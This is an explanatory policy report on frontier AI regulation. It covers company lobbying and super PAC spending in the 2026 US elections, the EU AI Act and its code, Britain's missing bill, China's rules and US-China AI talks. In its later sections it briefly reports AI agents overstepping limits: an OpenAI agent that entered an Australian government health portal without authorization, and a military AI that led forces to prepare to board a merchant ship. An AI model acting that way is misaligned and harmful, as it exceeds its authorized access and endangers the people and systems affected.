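The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to a handful of companies, and those companies disagree about whether states should pass such laws. They had already disagreed about California's SB 1047 in 2024.

A year earlier, their leaders had sounded much closer to agreement. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not. The statement did not commit anyone to a policy. By June 2026, OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive were funding opposite sides of a congressional primary.

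### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability, BigDATAwire (2023) reported. Only a pause or ban is stricter than licensing on the ladder of instruments. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him suggesting "licensing or registration requirements", which would also allow a weaker requirement. A developer that only has to register tells the government about its model but does not need permission to release it.

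In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, and that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had checked whether the model could carry out certain tasks on its own. A license that demanded such tests would have required little new work from OpenAI, while a new competitor would have had to build a testing program from scratch. In 2023, Marc Andreessen attacked this kind of arrangement as a cartel.

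In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) asked for a partnership with the Commerce Department that companies could join "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Officials would learn about the models' risks and abilities. In return, members would get classified information about threats, an easier route to federal contracts, and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gave the vetoed bill SB 1047 as an example of such a law.

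OpenAI did not make this protection depend on passing a test, publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents. It gave cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as examples of dangers, but did not mention loss of control. It counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and argued that they helped China, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones.

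Altman told senators in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). In another submission in October, OpenAI (2025) praised the Action Plan and discussed the electricity its data centers would need.

A simple explanation for OpenAI's move away from licensing between 2023 and 2025 is that it asked each government for something it might get. Senators from both parties wanted rules in 2023. By March 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order and Vice President Vance had given his Paris speech, which OpenAI quoted approvingly in its submission. Altman may also have come to think licensing unworkable. If OpenAI had proposed licensing only to shut out competitors, it would probably have wanted it more in 2025. By then DeepSeek had shown, in OpenAI's words, that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", so a barrier to entry would have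 been more useful.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the 2023 hearing, introduced a bill for compulsory testing in September 2025. The bill is closer to what Altman had suggested to them than anything OpenAI requested that year was.

### Anthropic's promises and its lobbying

Anthropic, like OpenAI, sells access to closed models, but it has taken a different position on state laws. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, warned senators in July 2023 that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out a biological attack. In June 2025 he wrote in the *New York Times* that the proposed ten-year moratorium on state laws was too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency standard. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September.

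In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic said the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026). That position leaves Anthropic free to accept federal preemption of state laws if Congress passes a strong enough law. OpenAI had asked for preemption in exchange for voluntary cooperation, so the two companies disagreed mainly about what the federal government should require before it overrode the states.

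In the same month, Anthropic weakened a safety promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will handle models as they become more dangerous. Since the first version in 2023, the company had pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks.

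SB 53, the state law Anthropic endorsed, would not make any developer pause, because each developer decides whether its own framework includes a pause. The law would therefore not stop the competition that had led Anthropic to abandon its pledge by mid-2026. A defender can still argue that the gift and the new policy are consistent, because a pause by one company does little good while its rivals carry on, and only a law could bind them all.

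A harsher critic would say that a pause had become too expensive for a company with fast-growing revenue. The new policy is consistent with both explanations. One way to tell them apart would be whether Anthropic supports giving the federal government the power to halt every company's models, including its own.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

In 2023 Microsoft proposed a plan similar to Altman's. Its paper *Governing AI* called for licenses for the most capable models and the data centers that run them, and for "safety brakes" on AI that controls infrastructure such as power grids. Microsoft owned such data centers and was OpenAI's largest investor, so it was well placed to obtain the licenses.

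In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium. Google and OpenAI had already asked the White House that spring to override state AI laws, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. The White House received more than 8,700 submissions, and Just Security lists preemption as one of several themes on which companies, trade groups and other organizations converged.

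Meta's interest differs because it let people download its best models for years, which would have made rules on monitoring or shutdown much harder for it to obey. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models are safer because many people can examine them, and that closing them would not keep them from China because its spies could steal them anyway.

Meta has put most of its political money into state politics. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that it gave $45 million to a committee that fights state AI bills and was putting another $65 million into two more, one for each party. It also launched a committee for California races. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, found only $1.9 million of spending by 23 June, mostly on state races in Texas and Illinois. The unspent money may still have influenced legislators, who knew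 that Meta could use it against them.

### xAI, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz

Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and founded xAI a few months later. He supported SB 1047 although it would have applied to his own company. xAI has been less enthusiastic about rules in practice. It weakened its promise to call the police in an emergency and sued Colorado over that state's AI law. The lawsuit concerned bias, not catastrophe, so it did not contradict Musk's support for SB 1047.

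Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of these companies, and it has fought mainly over where it may sell them. In January 2025 it condemned the Biden administration's rule on chip exports as a threat to economic growth worldwide. OpenAI, which buys chips, proposed keeping the rule's three tiers of countries, moving more countries into the top tier, and excluding China. The two companies agreed on state laws. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. He has also rejected the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accusing him of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

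Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm with stakes in OpenAI and hundreds of startups. It wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate AI development, and it wants Congress to override state AI laws. It presents itself as the defender of small companies that cannot afford lawyers.

This explains its hostility to licensing better than its hostility to the frontier laws, because almost no startup would face those laws' heavier duties. A venture firm might still fear that legislators would lower the revenue threshold for those duties, or that its startups would lose access to free models if Meta had to stop releasing them. It also hopes that some of its startups will grow past the threshold.

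Commercial interest explains Nvidia's position on chip exports and Meta's defense of open models quite well. It explains much less well why OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar products and customers, took opposite sides on state laws, and it doesn't explain Musk's support for SB 1047. The beliefs of founders and staff probably matter here. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had donated to his group, which opposes the preemption their employers had requested (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026).

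### How companies influence policy

In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* In 15 of the interviews, the experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in 9.

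The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Andreessen and David Sacks fear instead that companies will obtain strict rules that shut out competitors. The interviews record what informed people believe about corporate influence, but they cannot show how often that influence changes a decision.

According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge showed in 2025 that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor companies. OpenAI's March 2025 submission fits this pattern. In it, the company cited the security risks of frontier models to justify a voluntary partnership that would replace binding state laws.

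Much of what OpenAI requested also happened. It had suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", and Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed and refocused the institute that June. In July the Action Plan called for testing in partnership with developers, and in December Trump ordered a campaign against state laws. But this is weak evidence that OpenAI caused any of it, since the administration had made its preferences clear before the company wrote. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes even if the group has not captured the regulator.

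Tran and colleagues directly examined one channel of influence, the written comments that federal agencies often invite from the public when they consider a rule or want advice. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. The researchers collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies. After they removed very short submissions, mass mailings and duplicates, 2,664 comments remained, including 709 from businesses. They used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited, and checked its output against 101 documents they had labeled by hand.

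Businesses cited about four sources in a comment of typical length. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times and government bodies 2.2 times. Businesses relied mostly on websites and cited research articles 83% less often. Trade associations, which represent many of the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so some firms may leave the detailed argument to their associations.

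The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That seems right but limited. Their main comparison holds comment length constant, while the theory of information capture is about volume, so a company could still overwhelm an agency by writing a comment three times as long. The 709 business comments also come from firms of every kind, with no separate results for frontier developers. And citing little evidence may be a sign of strength, if a company expects officials to take its word.

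The researchers point out that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also find it awkward that an industry that calls for "evidence-based policymaking" supplies less evidence than almost everyone else.

### The super PACs

From August 2025, companies and investors also tried to change who sits in Congress. Woolf reports that Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million that month to two new super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future was the larger effort in federal races. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the group would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back.

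The group copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in the 2024 elections before Congress passed a law the industry wanted. The group works through Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and added a third arm, Building the Future, for candidates who support data centers. An affiliated nonprofit does not have to name its donors. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had hidden who ultimately received more than 90% of their spending by sending it through newly formed Delaware companies (Birnbaum, 2026).

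Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and has the same structure, with a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave the $20 million to the nonprofit on condition that it not be used for elections. The donation can still increase campaign spending, because the group can use it for public education and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic's employees also gave directly to the super PACs.

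The table draws on two Citation Needed trackers based on federal filings, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The overall totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million (to the nonprofit); Anthropic staff, $3.2 million, including $1 million from Amodei |
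| Spending for or against candidates, from filings | $37.3 million (late November) | $23.3 million (late October) |
| Total midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Largest single effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The totals are larger than the sums in the filings, probably because they include other costs and the nonprofits' advertising. Fundraising claims are even less reliable. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but the filings show $80.8 million. Some of the difference could be money given to the nonprofit or pledges that donors never paid.

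The leaders of the two groups disagree less than their ads suggest. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told CNBC that he wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" and said he did not oppose state laws as such. Carson said it would be natural to preempt state laws if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a New York assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. CNBC reports that the group supported the version of the act that Governor Hochul had negotiated but objected to the stricter one Bores had pushed for. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, by most accounts. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race in all,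 making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Even if the advertisements decided the race, they did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took Leading the Future's lack of celebration as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible for Bores's defeat.

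The group lost some support over the race. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in ten days around the vote, and its organizers credited a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

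### The general election

Leading the Future had $31 million ready in July, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) expected its biggest spending to come in the autumn. But the group then held back, and Sledge calculates that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. But according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future said it held back because it believed that money has more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates.

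The network spent heavily in only one competitive race, and its candidate lost. It spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. The nickname may have hurt Graham, but Democrats won in many unlikely places that night, so nobody can say how many votes she lost because of the industry's support.

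Public First outspent Leading the Future in both Manhattan and Florida, and its candidate lost both times. In Florida it spent $857,000 on Scott Singer, a Republican, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped with about $260,000. The winners Public First backed include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written major AI laws in their states. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that also opposes the industry, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, and both lost.

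### Did the money buy influence?

Leading the Future spent mostly in safe seats, so its record of 41 winners out of 48 could reflect its choice of candidates rather than the effect of its advertising. Suppose, using invented odds, that 40 of its candidates ran in safe seats with a 95% chance of winning each, and eight ran in close races with a 40% chance. One would expect 38 winners from the safe seats and about three from the close races, or 41 in total, even if the advertisements changed no votes. Public First's lower win rate is also hard to interpret, because it supported several Republicans in a year when Republicans did badly.

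The results are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy, since many of the advertisements avoided it. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that American Mission paid about $372,000 to air for Chris Gober, a Republican who won his primary in Texas. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China".

The industry's spending can influence politicians without changing an election result. A legislator who has read about Bores, for example, may decide not to sponsor an AI bill. But politicians also have to weigh public opinion. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be much more afraid of their voters than of the industry's spending. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Axios reported that Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White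 House had opposed, attacked the industry's money in his campaign for the state Senate and won.

The behavior of the politicians who received help is better evidence, and so far it is mixed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received more of its support than almost anyone, wants federal guardrails and has said that AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who got nearly $600,000, put more emphasis on keeping America competitive, but he might have done so without the money.

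The group may not need many loyal allies. A spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass the Senate without 60 votes, so a company that prefers no law only needs to keep enough senators from supporting a bill.

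## Where do the EU, the UK and China stand?

An American developer that wants to sell its models in the EU must meet the safety duties in EU law, whatever Congress decides. Britain's Labour Party promised a similar law in 2024 but had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. China regulates AI services closely, mainly for the content they produce for the public, and its officials talk about losing control of AI more readily than the Trump administration does.

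### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT surprised them, as Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) recount in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*.

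The strictest of these rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. A company can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add a smaller model it considers just as capable. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk because it also includes large-scale harm to public health or fundamental rights.

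The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

These duties are vague, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for outside evaluations in many cases. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries. Signatories have to report a serious security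 breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days even if nobody is hurt, which California's law does not require.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The EU does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. For models already on the market by August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

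The Act also has a gap before models reach the market, which is the stage at which OpenAI's agents caused trouble in July 2026. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping at that stage. Signatories to the code agree to consider risks throughout a model's life, but a company that never sold a model in Europe could argue that neither the Act nor the code applied to it.

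### Who pushed which way

The European Parliament wanted binding rules on general-purpose models in 2023, but France, Germany and Italy resisted. In November, a few weeks before the final negotiations, the three countries proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies lobbied against strict rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral. Chun and colleagues also describe lobbying by large American technology companies and by LAION, a German nonprofit that supports open-source AI.

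The three governments lost on the main point, since the duties became law, but they won concessions. The 10^25 threshold was reportedly a compromise between proposals of 10^24 and 10^26. Developers of open models below the threshold are exempt from much of the paperwork, though they must still respect copyright and summarize their training data. President Emmanuel Macron still complained after the deal that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented.

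By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, particularly on copyright. None of the leading Chinese developers signed. Mistral signed even though its chief executive had joined other European business leaders that July in asking for a two-year delay to much of the Act.

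The Commission first refused any delay, then proposed one in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had both asked for more time for business. Digital rights groups called the wider package a rollback of fundamental rights. The final law entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postpones the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

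The delay to Europe's AI law covers software for hiring, credit and similar uses. The Commission still gained its powers over frontier developers on schedule six days later. Industry got the most relief on the rules that affect the most companies. The safety duties still applied to a few large developers, most of which had already promised to follow the code.

### Britain's missing bill

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. In February 2024 his government accepted that developers of the most capable models would eventually need binding rules, but it wanted to understand the risks before legislating.

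Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, the party said in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's program, that it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but it announced no bill. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed their plans partly to stay close to the new Trump administration. A long dispute over whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work also made any AI bill harder to pass. The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier bill.

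The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is part of the science and technology department. It has more technical staff than most regulators, but no statutory power to demand a model, stop a release or fine anyone. In May 2024 the House of Commons science and technology committee said it was worried by reports that some developers had not given the institute access before release. Access has since been good in at least one important case, the pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra. A company might refuse such a test if the law treated it as an adversary, but it might also refuse under the present system if it had something to hide.

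The other parties differ more on what kind of regulator they want than on whether AI is dangerous. The Conservatives preferred to rely on existing regulators, although one of their peers, Lord Holmes, has introduced a bill to create an AI authority. In their 2024 manifestos, the Liberal Democrats called for one regulatory framework across all sectors, and the Greens called for a precautionary approach. Reform UK's manifesto had no policy on frontier models. In December 2025, *The Guardian* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

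Parliamentary committees have pressed for legislation since before the summit, but not always out of concern about catastrophe. In August 2023 the Commons committee urged the government to introduce a bill that autumn. In February 2024 the House of Lords communications committee said ministers had become too preoccupied with extreme risks. It judged a disaster with thousands of British deaths unlikely within three years but did not rule one out. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The bill it proposed would be broader than the one Labour promised, and a government could pass much of it without restricting a frontier developer.

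### What members of parliaments talk about

Labour promised binding rules in opposition but has hesitated to introduce them in office. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, found a similar gap between governments and oppositions, though they studied debate about AI and work, not catastrophic risk. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The sample includes Britain, the United States and 17 EU countries, but not China or the European Parliament.

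The researchers searched the speeches for words related to AI and automation, which left 19,411. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with jobs, skills, productivity or working conditions, about one in 285 of the whole collection. It labeled each by whether the speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party. On 538 speeches that a researcher labeled by hand, the model's labels for whether the speech concerned AI and work matched the researcher's 97.8% of the time. The model was somewhat less accurate on the finer labels.

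| Response | Share of all responses mentioned | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure, public AI projects |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, limits on surveillance, moratoria |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, AI literacy |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

Party families differed much more in how they described AI than in how often they discussed it. In about nine in ten speeches where they expressed a clear view, radical-left parties called AI a threat to workers, and their main response was regulation. Greens also leaned toward describing AI as a threat but split evenly between regulation and enablement. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally and favored enablement overall. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties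 mentioned opportunities in 80% to 86% of speeches with a clear view and threats in about a third, and some speeches mentioned both. The radical right's position is surprising because workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

Governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favor investment, even after the researchers controlled for party family, country and year. Opposition parties focused more on threats and regulation, though ideology mattered more than whether a party was in government. Governing parties may differ because their ministers have to answer for growth and public services, but the study cannot show that taking office changes a party's views.

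Protection for copyright, creative work and the media was the largest subject within regulation, at 36.1%, so the 21.8% should not be read as support for frontier safety laws. A social democrat who wants investment in AI at work could also want an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but the study did not measure this. Its results suggest why a British or European government might find it easier to announce a data center than a safety bill.

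### How China speaks of losing control

Some of China's official texts warn directly about the dangers of AI. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 under the direction of the country's internet regulator. The framework lists the danger that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. A second version, from September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its basic principles and discusses the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

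The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. China's binding rules mostly deal with other subjects. Chun and colleagues describe how officials, with help from academics, companies and think tanks, write separate laws for particular uses, including recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Under the generative AI measures of August 2023, services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Their output must uphold "core socialist values". China has since required labels on AI-generated content, and its rules for AI companions and other services that imitate people apply from July 2026.

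China's rules are stricter than anything in the United States in one respect, because a company may have to satisfy officials before it offers a chatbot to the public. But the officials mainly check for forbidden content. The 2023 measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous model that is only being tested internally. China therefore has something close to licensing for public services but no comparable duty aimed at catastrophic risk. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments similar to those Western companies had made.

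China presents itself abroad as the country that wants everyone to have AI and a say in governing it. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that all countries, whatever their size, have an equal right to develop AI, and that AI should remain under human control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. The appeal to equal rights also serves China's interests, since it implies that American limits on chip sales are unfair.

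Chen's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a feature from the state broadcaster CCTV, makes a related argument about AI agents "crossing the line". Its cases include an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health portal and a military AI system that led American forces to prepare to board an ordinary merchant ship. A Chinese official can sincerely fear such accidents and also enjoy pointing out that Americans caused them. China's statements alone don't show how far it would restrain its own developers. A binding requirement that they test for loss of control before training or internal use would be much better evidence.

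### Who signed what at the summits

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is still the clearest statement on catastrophic risk that both the United States and China have signed. It said that frontier models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The texts from later summits had more signatories but said less about catastrophic risk.

| Summit | Main text | Who signed | Who did not |
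|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | None of the leading AI powers present |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement on severe risks and how to set thresholds for them | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organizations, including China, India and the EU | US and UK |
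| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI's benefits and wider access to it | Almost 90 countries and organizations, including the US, UK and China | None of the leading AI powers |

The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul were more specific than any of these four texts, none of which is binding.

The United States and Britain may have had opposite motives for refusing to sign the Paris statement. Vance had just attacked excessive regulation, and the United States would not join a text about inclusion and global governance. The British government said the text was not clear enough about governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It could therefore claim to have refused because the text was too weak, though critics suspected that it also wanted to please Washington.

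The United States signed the New Delhi declaration without changing its policy. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was compatible with that position because the declaration is voluntary and is about spreading AI's benefits.

### The US–China dialogue

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks about AI, and officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, the two leaders agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump revived the idea of talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026.

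China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September under their trade consultation mechanism, China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington and told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, as Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reported.

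After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". Trump said that Xi seemed to like his term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Since the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, the dialogue's name is no evidence that the two countries have discussed systems far more capable than people.

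In a speech on 10 November, Bessent explained what the United States wanted. Besides the alert channel, he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This could be useful even without mutual trust, because better tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons protect both countries. Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks are harder to share, since they can also reveal its strengths to an opponent.

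Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also told the summit "we have to watch it" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He later said on NBC that he and Xi had agreed at least minimal safeguards were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*).

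The main result of the Shenzhen meeting was an understanding on military AI, which Bessent described on television the next day. He gave two versions of it, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second is much weaker, because a general could approve an offensive and then let software choose every target.

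VOA noted that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese account says that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but names no limits on military systems. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by late November how the understanding would work. The understanding covers more decisions than the 2024 nuclear agreement but is much less precise.

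The talks have not slowed the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House security official, thought the modest September agreement might already be near the limit of what US-China relations allow.

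The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the incident channel was already running. But in his speech a month later, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

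Officials would also have to decide what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country would likely trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If they did, many break-ins would not be reported through the channel.

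Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The United States still has no such rule. In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent entered the health portal in June. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have shortened that delay, because American officials cannot pass on a warning they have not received.

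## Did ChatGPT and DeepSeek move positions?

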